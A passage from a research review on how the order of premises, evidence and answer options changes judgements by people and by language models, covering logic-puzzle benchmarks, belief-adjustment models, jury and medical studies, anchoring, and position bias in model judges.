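Another problem concerns a rink with red, green, blue and yellow bumper cars. The rewritten version mentions the yellow cars just before a sentence that begins with "They" and gives the number of blue cars. "They" originally meant the people at the rink, but it could now seem to mean the yellow cars. GPT-4-turbo misread the sentence and answered 53 instead of 23. Part of the R-GSM effect may therefore come from ambiguity that the new order introduced.

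### Reordering and rewording in newer models

Jiang and Zhai separated reordering from rewording in October 2026. In their line puzzles, turning the premises into their converses changed far more answers than reordering them did. It also did more harm to accuracy:

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| None (same prompt sent again) | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Premises in a new order | 93.2% | 93.6% |
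| Half the premises reworded | 90.3% | 84.8% |
| All premises reworded | 84.1% | 82.4% |
| All reworded and in a new order | 84.1% | 82.9% |

Reordering alone cost at most 1.4 points. Rewording every premise left GPT-4.1 another 9.1 points lower and GPT-5 another 11.2.

The comparison does not show that newer models have overcome the effect that Chen and colleagues found. It did not include forward order, and a model can answer the line puzzles from one premise, in which case the order of the others makes little difference.

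Jiang and Zhai's other results suggest that the line puzzles are much easier than searching for a proof. They gave eight models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, a second set of puzzles made of "if" rules in nonsense words, much like those about Alice. With 32 rules, all eight models scored within four percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing, whereas GPT-4.1 had correctly answered 99.5% of the line puzzles with 32 people. The researchers kept the rules in a fixed order, so these puzzles don't test the effect of order either.

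More reasoning made GPT-5.4 almost perfectly accurate on lines of up to 1,024 people and also made its answers more consistent. With reasoning off, the model gave the same answer to a puzzle and to an equivalent version, reordered and partly reworded, 79.2% of the time. At high reasoning effort, it did so 99.4% of the time.

Failures appeared again in a separate test using puzzles with 2,048 people in line. At high effort, GPT-5.4 solved 94.0% of the original puzzles but only 65.0% of the reworded, equivalent versions. Length may not be the whole reason, because the researchers also changed which premises they reworded. In the shorter puzzles, the reworded premises all described neighbours towards the back of the line. In the longest ones, each premise had an even chance of being reworded, so the two phrasings were mixed randomly along the line.

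### When the proof needs every rule

A harder test from the same month has no such shortcut. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, wrote 2,400 problems in Prolog, a programming language for logic. The model must say whether a given statement follows from a set of facts and rules in random order. When the statement follows, the proof uses every rule and fact. The researchers created the other problems by altering one fact so that the proof fails.

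The eight models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with reasoning effort set to high where available. All eight were nearly perfect on the shallowest problems. When the longest path through the proof had more than 10 steps, most were close to guessing. GPT-5.5 did best, but was only 67% accurate at 20 steps. Ordinary Prolog software solves the largest of these problems in half a second.

As the problems grew, most models increasingly answered that the statement did not follow. GPT-5.5's reasoning summaries show that it often began a proof correctly, then treated a necessary fact as missing even though it was in the prompt. GPT-4-turbo made a similar mistake with shuffled rules in 2024, answering that there was no proof.

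Al-Negheimish and colleagues did not try the same problems in forward order, so their results don't show whether the shuffling caused the errors. The prompts were also very long, with about 62,000 tokens in the largest problems, and length alone can cause errors. When four of the models only had to check whether a fact was in the prompt, their average accuracy fell from 99.1% with a prompt of about 130 tokens to 85.5% with one of about 2,600.

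*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested reasoning models on puzzles about whether a list of logical statements can all be true together. The researchers compared the systematic order in which a program generated the statements with a random order. The order had a statistically significant effect on the accuracy of four models in every type of puzzle. In one type, the models did better with the random order. The researchers suggest that related statements next to each other can form a misleading pattern, which leads a model to settle on the wrong structure too early.

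No one seems to have tested the effect of premise order in isolation on the models released in autumn 2026. Jiang and Zhai compared reordering the premises with repeating an identical prompt, but only on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and GPT-5 did almost no reasoning before it answered.

### The same answer from different internal states

A model could meet the invariance standard by converting every version of a problem into one standard form. Its internal state would then be much the same whatever the order of the rules. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, looked for signs of this in 16 small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training.

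The problems listed rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, mixed with irrelevant ones, and the model had to find G(F(3)). Tao gave each model 100 problems in the same 50 orders. For each order, Tao averaged the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model just before it starts to answer. Tao then measured how far apart these averages were, relative to how much the numbers varied between problems in the same order.

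The more accurate models kept the orders more distinct. The rank correlation between accuracy and distinctness ranged from 0.62 to 0.86 across three versions of the task, although the weakest correlation was no longer statistically significant once Tao controlled for model size. So the better models had not reduced the problem to a form independent of order by the time they began to answer. The correlation doesn't show that keeping track of order made them more accurate, and the measure of distinctness may partly reflect superficial differences in where each number appeared in the prompt. Because Tao averaged accuracy over all 50 orders, the results also don't show how much reordering changed the answers.

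### Fallacies and reversed premises

A model could also resemble people in the kind of mistake it makes. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, tested this with the erotetic theory of reasoning. According to this theory, people treat a premise with several possibilities as a question and later premises as clues to its answer. They keep the possibilities that best match the clues and drop the others, which saves effort but sometimes eliminates a possibility that the premises still allow.

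One of the theory's examples has two premises about a card game. The first is that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. The second is that Sally has a king. In an earlier experiment, 60% of people said it follows that Mary has an ace. The king in the second premise matches the first possibility, so they forgot about John. But Sally could have a king even if the second possibility is true, so nothing follows about Mary. According to the theory, people can correct the mistake by asking a further question that makes them consider John's queen again.

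Richardson and colleagues used a computer version of the theory to generate 383 problems for which it predicts a fallacy. They gave the problems to 38 models, the strongest of which included GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ranked the models by their scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

Models with higher scores did not give more correct answers, but a larger share of their wrong answers matched the predicted human fallacy. This relationship was modest, with a rank correlation of 0.36 and many exceptions. The total number of fallacies did not rise significantly with a model's score.

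The researchers then reversed the premises, which turned between 20% and 88% of fallacies into correct answers, depending on the model. The figure was 68% for GPT-4.5 and 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper found the improvement statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models.

These percentages probably overstate the effect of order. They count the fallacies that became correct answers but not any correct answers that became fallacies. They also don't account for answers that would have changed if the researchers had sent the same prompt again.

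The paper's own example also doesn't isolate the effect of order. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, read that either A or B was true, and then that A was either true or false. The second premise adds no information, but the model concluded that A was true. It avoided this mistake when the uninformative premise came first, but that version also changed the story from psychic powers to bioengineered organisms. The theory predicts the same fallacy in both orders, since A is the possibility that the two premises share. Claude 3.7 Sonnet committed the fallacy on another problem of this form, even with the uninformative premise first.

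Richardson and colleagues describe the effect of reversal as mirroring human order effects, citing the experiments by Girotto and colleagues, but the match is not close. Reversing the premises helped people draw a valid conclusion, modus tollens, that they would otherwise have missed. It had no statistically significant effect on the two fallacies tested, whereas in models it seems to have prevented fallacies. The human fallacies also involved "if" rules, while many of the models' problems depended on "either-or" statements. The human results therefore don't contradict the model results, but they don't provide a parallel either. To find out whether people show the same effect, researchers would have to give them the models' problems in both orders.

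### Rules with exceptions

Everyday rules usually allow exceptions. "Birds fly" is true even though penguins don't, and linguists call such statements generics. If Tweety is a bird, it is reasonable to conclude that Tweety flies, until one learns that Tweety is a penguin. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) tested 28 models from the generation of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 on inferences of this kind. In the main test, the models had to answer with just "yes" or "no".

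Three of the inferences had two premises, which the researchers presented in both orders. The first was the exception-tolerant form of modus ponens, as in the example about Tweety. Models typically did better when the fact about Tweety came before the generic. But when the prompt also contained worked examples, they often did better with the generic first.

The second was the corresponding form of modus tollens, such as "Adults have driving licences; Mary doesn't have one; so Mary isn't an adult." This is the closest match to the human experiments, in which people did better when "not q" came first. Mistral 7B, Code Llama 13B and versions of GPT-4o also did better when the fact about Mary came first. Versions of GPT-4 Turbo, which is made by the same company as GPT-4o, did worse with that order, and one of them fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

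The third inference combined two generic statements, as in "Sparrows are birds; birds fly; so sparrows fly." Changing the order of the premises raised Code Llama 13B's score from 0% to about 80% but again lowered GPT-4 Turbo's.

The large change in Code Llama's score between premise orders may have little to do with reasoning. The expected answer to all three inferences was "yes", so an order that only made a model more likely to say "yes" would have raised its score. Girotto and colleagues addressed this problem in people by checking that the order that helped with modus tollens did not also produce more fallacies. Kirkpatrick and Sterken included problems with the answer "no" elsewhere in their study, but not among the three inferences they used to compare premise orders.

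## How the order of evidence sways human judgement

Unlike the premises of a logic puzzle, which settle the answer, the evidence in a trial or a medical diagnosis usually only makes a conclusion more or less likely, and people have to combine several uncertain pieces into one judgement. Many experiments have found that the order of the pieces changes that judgement. Some find primacy, in which the earliest items have extra influence, and others find recency, in which the latest items do.

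### Why order should not matter

The usual standard for such judgements is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow when stated as odds. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose a juror starts with odds of 1 to 1 (a probability of 50%) that a defendant is guilty. A witness's testimony is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty, so its likelihood ratio is 4. An alibi is four times as likely if the defendant is innocent, so its ratio is ¼.

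- Testimony first: 1 × 4 × ¼ = 1
- Alibi first: 1 × ¼ × 4 = 1

The juror's estimate reaches 80% in the first case and 20% in the second, but ends at 50% in both because the order of multiplication doesn't change the product.

This calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once we know whether the defendant is guilty, neither piece makes the other more or less likely. If the witness and the person giving the alibi had talked beforehand, the juror would have to judge the second piece in light of the first. The final answer should still not depend on the order because, as *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) explains, the probability of seeing both A and B if the hypothesis is true is the same as the probability of seeing both B and A.

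### The belief-adjustment model

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed the best-known account of how people depart from this standard in 1992. In their belief-adjustment model, a person holds a current belief between 0 and 1 and changes it after each piece of evidence:

new belief = old belief + weight × evidence

Evidence is scored from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). Negative evidence is weighted in proportion to the current belief, and positive evidence in proportion to one minus the current belief. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect, in which negative evidence lowers a strong belief more than a weak one and positive evidence raises it less.

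Here is what happens to a belief of 0.5 after evidence of +0.6 and −0.6, if the person is fully sensitive to both:

| Order | After the first piece | After the second piece |
|---|---|---|
| Positive first | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Negative first | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

The first piece of evidence moves this person to 0.8 or 0.2, the same as the juror using Bayes' rule. The second moves them too far, past the 0.5 that the juror returned to, so they end up on the side of whichever piece came last.

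If the positive piece has strength *a* and the negative piece has strength *b*, the final beliefs in the two orders differ by *a* × *b*, whatever the starting belief. In the example, that is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The order of two positive pieces makes no difference, because each one shrinks the remaining distance to 1 by a fixed proportion. The model therefore predicts a recency effect for mixed evidence and no order effect for evidence that all points the same way.

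*A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* describes an experiment that found an order effect in a realistic medical judgement. In it, 315 physicians estimated the probability that a woman had an infection. From her complaint alone, they put it at 67%. Those who next read her history and the results of a physical examination raised their estimate to 78%, then lowered it to 51% after seeing her laboratory tests. Those who saw the laboratory tests first lowered their estimate to 44%, then raised it to 59% after reading the history and examination results.

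The first step in each order measures how strong each piece of evidence seemed when it came first. With those strengths, Bayes' rule gives a final answer of about 58% in both orders, while the belief-adjustment model gives 51% when the laboratory tests come last and 63% when they come first. The physicians who saw the tests last ended at the belief-adjustment model's figure, and those who saw them first ended very close to the Bayesian answer. This calculation is rough because it treats the average of many physicians' beliefs as one person's belief.

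### When primacy should appear

The formula alone never produces primacy with mixed evidence. Hogarth and Einhorn derived primacy by also considering how people give their answers. People either state a new belief after each piece of evidence (step-by-step judgement) or state one belief after seeing all of it (end-of-sequence judgement). The predictions for mixed evidence are as follows.

| Evidence | Step by step | End of sequence |
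|---|---|---|
| Short series, simple items | Recency | Primacy |
| Short series, complex items | Recency | Recency |
| Long series | Shift towards primacy | Shift towards primacy |

When people see a few simple pieces of evidence and answer only at the end, they can start from the first piece and adjust once for all the others, which gives the first piece extra influence. Complex evidence is too much to hold in memory for a single adjustment, so people update their beliefs as they go, even if nobody asks them to. In a long series, they tire, and later pieces change their beliefs less.

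### Tests on mixed evidence and on experts

The prediction of recency for mixed evidence has held up fairly well. Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993), in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, found it even in people they had trained to understand the task and assess the evidence. As predicted, the effect was larger when the two pieces of evidence differed more in value. But its size also depended on this difference when both pieces pointed the same way, where the model predicts no effect. This is consistent with people averaging the pieces instead of adding them up, because a mildly favourable fact that follows a very favourable one would lower the average.

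Practice doesn't seem to remove the effect either. *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) describes three experiments in which people classified planes as hostile or commercial from two clues, the route and the identification signal. After each trial, they learned whether they were right. The results generally matched the belief-adjustment model.

Order also affects professionals' judgement. Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts (1990), in *The influence of information presentation order on professional tax judgment*, gave tax professionals information about ambiguous tax treatments. The order changed both how reasonable they judged a treatment to be and whether they recommended it to the client. The client's preference had no effect. *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, by the same researchers, found this pattern only in experienced professionals. Inexperienced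 ones were swayed by the client's preference but not by order. Experience may have protected professionals against the client's influence while leaving them open to order effects.

The same expert can show primacy in one case and recency in another. In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing of Patriot Air Defense Officers*, Adelman studied officers in a Patriot missile simulator. The most recent information had more influence than earlier information unless the officers could explain it away, in which case the earlier information had more influence. The belief-adjustment formula doesn't represent whether a fact can be explained away, because it takes the strength of each piece of evidence as given.

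*When negative evidence increases confidence* (McKenzie, Lee and Chen, 2002) reports that after hearing a case for one side of a dispute, people sometimes became more confident in that side when the other side made a weak case. This result also fits poorly with the belief-adjustment model, in which evidence against a conclusion can only lower belief in it, as in Bayes' rule with fixed likelihood ratios. People may have expected a stronger reply and taken its weakness as support for the first side.

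### Prosecution and defence

Order matters in court, where one side has to speak last. In England the defence may address the court before the verdict, while in US federal trials the government gives a final rebuttal. Research on mock jurors has produced mixed results on whether speaking first or last is better. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado (2025) cite three studies from the 1980s that found primacy and a longer list that found recency. They suspected that the results differed because of how people gave their judgements.

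In one experiment, 159 people read a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor wrongly convicted of murdering her two baby sons. Each person read four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. One group judged the probability of guilt after every piece, while the other judged it only after each complete set.

| How people judged | Prosecution last | Defence last |
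|---|---|---|
| After every piece | 67% | 48% |
| After each set of four | No significant difference | No significant difference |

People who judged the evidence step by step gave more weight to what came later, a recency effect that the belief-adjustment model predicts. For complex tasks such as a criminal case, the model also predicts recency when people judge only once, after all the evidence, but none appeared. In a second study, 93 people judged the first set of evidence piece by piece and the second set as a whole. Their final averages were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

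Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who see a whole set of evidence at once build a story of what happened from it. A story depends on how well the facts fit together, so which side's facts came first matters little. The results are consistent with this explanation but aren't a direct test of it.

The researchers also asked people how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if not, and applied Bayes' rule to the answers. In the step-by-step group, people's judgements at each stage did not differ significantly from the calculated ones. That seems to conflict with the recency effect, since Bayes' rule gives the same final answer in either order if each piece of evidence is rated as equally strong in both. But people could have rated the same evidence as stronger when it came later, or small departures from Bayes' rule at each stage could have added up over eight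 pieces.

In *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors*, Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues (2011) use the mathematics of quantum physics in a rival theory, but they do not claim that the brain is a quantum computer. In this theory, people consider each kind of evidence from a different point of view, and each change of viewpoint alters their state of belief. Considering evidence A before B can therefore lead to a different final belief than considering B before A. In an experiment, 291 people judged criminal cases with strong or weak arguments on each side, and the quantum model fitted their answers better than two earlier models with the same number of adjustable parameters. This means that the equations describe the pattern well, but it is weaker evidence that people switch viewpoints in this way.

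### First impressions about causes

Primacy is easier to find when people form an early hypothesis. In *Primacy in causal strength judgments*, by Dennis and Ahn, 17 students viewed 40 cases, each showing whether a patient had eaten an exotic plant and whether the patient had a reaction. The plant and the reaction mostly went together in one half of the cases and mostly occurred separately in the other half, so overall they were unrelated.

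Students rated how far the plant caused the reaction, from −100 (strongly prevents it) to 100 (strongly causes it). The average was 17.05 when the supporting cases came first and −3.04 when they came last. In further experiments, Dennis and Ahn found that fatigue was unlikely to explain the difference. They propose that people form a belief about the cause from the first cases, then either look for cases that confirm it or adjust it too little.

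A third possibility is that the first impression changes what later facts seem to mean. In three experiments, Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007), in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*, found that people rated new information about an option more favourably if they already liked the option. They also describe a study in which researchers asked people to choose between two brands and presented favourable facts about one brand first. Around 70% chose that brand. A person who reasons this way could weigh each fact correctly as they interpreted it and still reach an answer that depends on the order of the facts.

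Other experiments on causal learning have found recency effects. Rottman and Zhang (2025), in *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, note that primacy and recency effects are both usually subtle, and that people shift towards recency when another task occupies their working memory. One explanation is that people need working memory to hold on to an initial hypothesis, and without enough of it they fall back on a simpler process of updating a single estimate.

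### How many people show an order effect

Most of these studies report averages, which can hide large differences between people. If a third of mock jurors shifted by 57 percentage points and everyone else ignored the order, the average would shift by 19 points, the gap Qiao and Lagnado found.

Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, showed the same people signals in several different orders. Participants used four signals, each correct with a known probability, to judge which of two states was true, and reported their belief after every signal. In the key sequences, three signals pointed to one state and one pointed to the other. If both states are equally likely at first, the correct final belief in the state with three signals is 94% when each signal is correct 80% of the time, and 69% when each is correct 60% of the time. The position of the odd signal doesn't change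 these values.

Only a quarter to a third of participants were swayed by the order of the signals. The majority gave much the same answer in nearly every order. Among those who were swayed, final beliefs were between 25.3 and 56.9 points lower when the conflicting signal came last than when it came earlier. Many of them ended up favouring the wrong state, although three of the four signals supported the right one. An earlier conflicting signal barely affected their final beliefs, because they corrected themselves after the next signal.

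A second test is evidence against the belief-adjustment model, in which the next belief depends only on the current belief and the new evidence, not on how the person arrived at the current belief. Sarnoff gave participants a ready-made starting probability and a single signal, then compared their answers with those they gave from the same belief in the middle of a sequence. The answers differed in both groups. Among the order-dependent minority, a conflicting fourth signal left beliefs 12 points lower than the same signal did when participants started from a ready-made probability. Something about seeing a run of signals broken therefore explains their overreaction, which a high belief alone does not.

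The majority passed the test for order effects but were still not good Bayesians. Their beliefs became more extreme over a sequence than in the single-signal task, by as much as 15 points.

### Anchoring and framing

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number they saw earlier, even when that number is irrelevant. Tversky and Kahneman described a classic experiment in *Science* in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

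Another of their experiments is a pure order effect. Two groups of high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product:

| Problem | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 | 512 |
| 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 | 2,250 |

Two groups of students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and the other saw the same numbers in descending order. Both products are 40,320, but in five seconds a student can do only the first few multiplications and must guess the rest. Those first steps give a small number in ascending order and a larger one in descending order, and both groups adjusted far too little from these partial results.

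Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring in general as adjustment that stops too soon. Bond and colleagues report that many researchers now prefer another explanation, that the anchor brings to mind facts consistent with it. Someone who has just considered whether the figure is as high as 65% will have thought of reasons why it might be. Hogarth and Einhorn also treated belief revision as anchoring and adjustment, with the current belief as the anchor, but their formula produces recency because its adjustments are too large.

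Framing changes the wording of a problem but not the facts. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, from 1981, a disease is expected to kill 600 people and there are two programmes to fight it. One group of 152 people read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

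Both effects held up in Many Labs (Klein et al., 2014), which repeated 13 well-known effects with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. The disease problem again produced a clear framing effect, but it was about half the original size (0.60 standard deviations, compared with 1.13). Four anchoring questions, such as one about the distance from San Francisco to New York, produced larger effects than in the original study. Those anchors were figures for the quantity itself, such as 1,500 miles, so people had some reason to take them as a hint. The replication is therefore evidence that first numbers pull estimates towards them, but weaker evidence that plainly irrelevant numbers, such as the result of spinning a wheel, do so as strongly.

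### When it is sensible to favour recent evidence

Some psychologists argue that giving more weight to recent evidence is often reasonable. Rottman and Zhang give the example of Benadryl, an allergy medicine that makes many people tired at first but not after several days of use. Someone deciding whether to take it tomorrow should give more weight to this week's experience than to last week's. The order of the experiences is itself evidence, because it shows how the drug's effect is changing.

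Giving more weight to recent evidence also saves memory. A person could remember only a running estimate and move it, say, a fifth of the way towards each new result. Suppose a medicine works for five days and then fails for five. Counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, an estimate that starts at 0 climbs to 0.67 and then falls to 0.22. If the five failures come first, it ends at 0.67. The true average is 0.5 in both cases, so this method misjudges how often the medicine worked. But it may well predict tomorrow's result better than the average would if the medicine's effect really is changing.

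Some evidence suggests that people choose between these uses. Rottman and Zhang describe a study in which participants weighted all their experiences about equally when judging the strength of a cause, but relied more on recent ones when predicting what would happen next. If participants could remember only a running estimate, they would have had to use it to answer both questions.

Even a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule can give answers that depend on the order of the questions if the questions themselves carry information. In the model proposed in *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates*, each question works like a small experiment by prompting people to reflect on their beliefs. If they think the answers to two questions are related, answering one changes their answer to the other.

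Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, object to treating every order effect as a sign of unreliable judgement. They argue that the principle behind this inference is ambiguous, and that it is false on one reading. On the other reading, the principle would also count against memory, perception and testimony, which are sensitive to order in the same sense, and the evidence that people violate it is weak.

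These defences apply to some experiments much better than others. In Sarnoff's task, the true state stayed fixed while the signals came in, so a recent signal could not reveal a change. The facts of a crime also don't change between the two speeches in a trial. A juror who leans towards the last speaker may be using a habit that works well for medicines and the weather, but in court it favours whichever side the rules of procedure put last.

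## How order, anchors and wording sway language models' judgements

The order of evidence can change a language model's judgement, just as it can change a person's. In May 2026, Paruchuri and colleagues tested 18 models that handle both images and text, six of them commercial and 12 with downloadable weights. They took questions from 12 existing collections, put the parts of each question in different orders, and collected more than 400,000 answers. Every model changed some of its answers when the order changed.

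### Five kinds of reordering

The researchers reordered five kinds of material:

- the answer options of a multiple-choice question
- short passages of evidence
- whole documents, as ranked by a search system
- sets of images
- mixtures of text and images

They tried six orders of each item and counted a flip if any of the six answers differed. When they moved the answer options, they compared the text of the chosen options rather than the letters, since moving the options changes which one is labelled "B". With mixtures of text and images, the models mostly answered in their own words. Another model judged whether each answer was correct, and a flip was a change in that verdict.

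This is the share of items on which some of the models flipped:

| Model | Options | Passages | Documents | Images | Text and images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 11% | 13% | 8% | 10% | 25% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | 24% | 11% | 13% | 26% | 17% |
| Gemini-Flash 3 | 17% | 20% | 13% | 14% | 26% | 18% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 9% | 23% | 26% | 15% | 24% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 27% | 34% | 29% | 26% | 38% | 31% |
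| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 79% | 72% | 41% | 35% | 84% | 62% |
| All 18 models | 36% | 41% | 26% | 24% | 50% | 35% |

A model that is robust to one kind of reordering may be sensitive to another. ChatGPT 5.5 had the lowest flip rate when the order of the options changed, but it flipped more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.7 when the order of the documents changed.

More capable models flipped less often, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between ability and flip rate. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a model that answers an item correctly in all six orders can't flip on it. The researchers also estimated ability from the same answers they used to count flips.

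Order had no reliable effect when the researchers shuffled descriptions of software tools and the request made clear which tool the model needed. It also did not matter when they shuffled the worked examples before a school maths problem.

### Six chances to change

Researchers find more flips when they try more orders, since an extra order can reveal a new disagreement but can't remove an old one. Suppose a model randomly gives the less likely of two answers to a question 5% of the time. Two calls will disagree about 10% of the time, but six calls will produce at least one disagreement about 26% of the time. Flip rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same number of orders. In a trial on medical questions, three orders revealed most, but not all, of the flips that six did.

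Order affects accuracy less than one might expect from the flip rates. Across 26 sets of results, mostly from the Gemini models, an average of 62.9% of answers were correct with a single order. Using knowledge of the answers to choose the most helpful order would have raised this to 67.4%, while the least helpful order would have lowered it to 58.0%.

As their main control, Paruchuri and colleagues repeated identical prompts, but only on the two Gemini models and at temperature zero. On medical questions, Gemini-Pro 3.1 changed its answer on 20% of items when the order of the passages varied and on 11% when it stayed the same. For Gemini-Flash 3, the figures were 21% and 15%, so most of its changes might have happened without any reordering. At temperatures of 0.7 and above, random variation accounted for nearly all the changes on these questions.

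The Claude and ChatGPT models had no matching control, and their providers did not let the researchers set the temperature to zero. In a smaller check, the researchers sent each prompt three times, and the answers disagreed in 6% of cases for Claude Opus 4.7 and 29% for ChatGPT 5.5. The overall averages of 17% and 19% therefore don't show which of these models is more sensitive to order.

In the same check, the researchers took the majority answer from each set of three calls and counted flips again. The flip rates changed by no more than four percentage points, which they took as a sign that noise did not dominate the results. The check supports this only partly, because taking the majority of three makes answers more stable when a model clearly favours one, but a model equally likely to give either of two answers will still flip at random.

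### Confidence and explanations

The researchers tested whether seven models express doubt about the answers most likely to flip. They showed each model three passages of medical evidence, one at a time, and asked for a confidence between 0 and 1 after each. They then compared the final confidence with the flip rate. If a model was 90% confident, for example, they expected flips on 10% of items.

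All seven models flipped more often than their confidence implied. The gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62 for ChatGPT 5.4-mini. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because a confidence of 90% applies to a single answer, while the flip rate is based on six chances to change. But that alone can't explain a gap of 62 points, at least for a model whose stated confidence is near 100%.

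Paruchuri and colleagues had Gemini-Pro classify the explanations given with the answers in 126 flips. It judged that in 58% of them the model had used the content of the options or evidence to rationalise its answer. In those cases, a reader who saw only one of the answers would have found a plausible argument and no hint that order had played a part. The labels are rough, since three judging models agreed only moderately with one another.

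### Where the answer sits in a list or a long input

In 2024, Liu and colleagues reported that models did worse when the relevant document was in the middle of a long prompt than when it was at either end, an effect they called "lost in the middle".

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* that the effect is now small in English. They gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document between five positions from first to last. In a separate test, they used about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and put the correct answer at A every time, then at B, then C, then D. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst positions.

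| Model | Correct option moved, answer only | Correct option moved, chain of thought | Relevant document moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

The document test used 500 questions in each language, so chance could explain part of a gap of two or three points. Chance alone would usually put the best of five scores at least a little above the worst.

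Position mattered more in some other languages. With chain of thought, the gap in the multiple-choice test rose to 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and to 29.5 points for Qwen3-32B in Arabic. Examples in the prompt could also create a bias. Li and colleagues added five solved questions to the prompt and asked for an answer without reasoning. In this setup, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct option moved from A to B. They suggest that the correct answers in the solved questions may have been unevenly spread across the letters.

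Li and colleagues, working mainly from tests of DeepSeek models, concluded that models with extended reasoning are nearly immune to position bias. In the audit by Paruchuri and colleagues, even commercial models with reasoning switched on changed their answers on 13% to 31% of items. These findings seem to conflict, but the two teams measured different things. Li and colleagues compared average accuracy between positions, so changes in opposite directions cancelled out, while Paruchuri and colleagues counted every change, including some random ones.

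Reasoning seems to reduce order effects, particularly on hard questions, but it didn't eliminate them. On hard medical questions, Gemini-Pro 3.1's flip rate fell from 41% to 28% as its reasoning allowance rose from about 1,000 tokens to 24,000, the highest setting. On easier questions, the flip rate stayed at around 10% whatever the allowance.

Where information appears in a text can also affect whether a model includes it in a summary. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four older models summarise product reviews and news interviews. About 6% of the summaries were clearly closer in meaning to the first third of the text than to the middle third. Since many writers put their main point first, some of these may simply have been good summaries.

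### Models as judges

Developers often use one model to judge which of two answers from other models is better. If the judge favours whichever answer comes first, the order could decide the winner.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges. On a standard set of 2,391 comparisons, they showed each pair of answers in both orders and recorded how often the judge chose the first answer. A judge with no overall preference for either position would choose it half the time.

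| Judge | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 points |

Before the test, Norman and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, which they classed as reasoning models, would all stay within 5 points, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

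Repeating the same comparison doesn't reveal position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had the largest biases but gave almost perfectly repeatable verdicts, because a judge that always prefers the same position repeats the same mistake. A judge with a small overall bias can still change its verdicts when the answers swap places, since it may favour the first answer in some pairs and the second in others, and these tendencies can cancel out. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges changed between 25% and 50% of their verdicts after such a swap.

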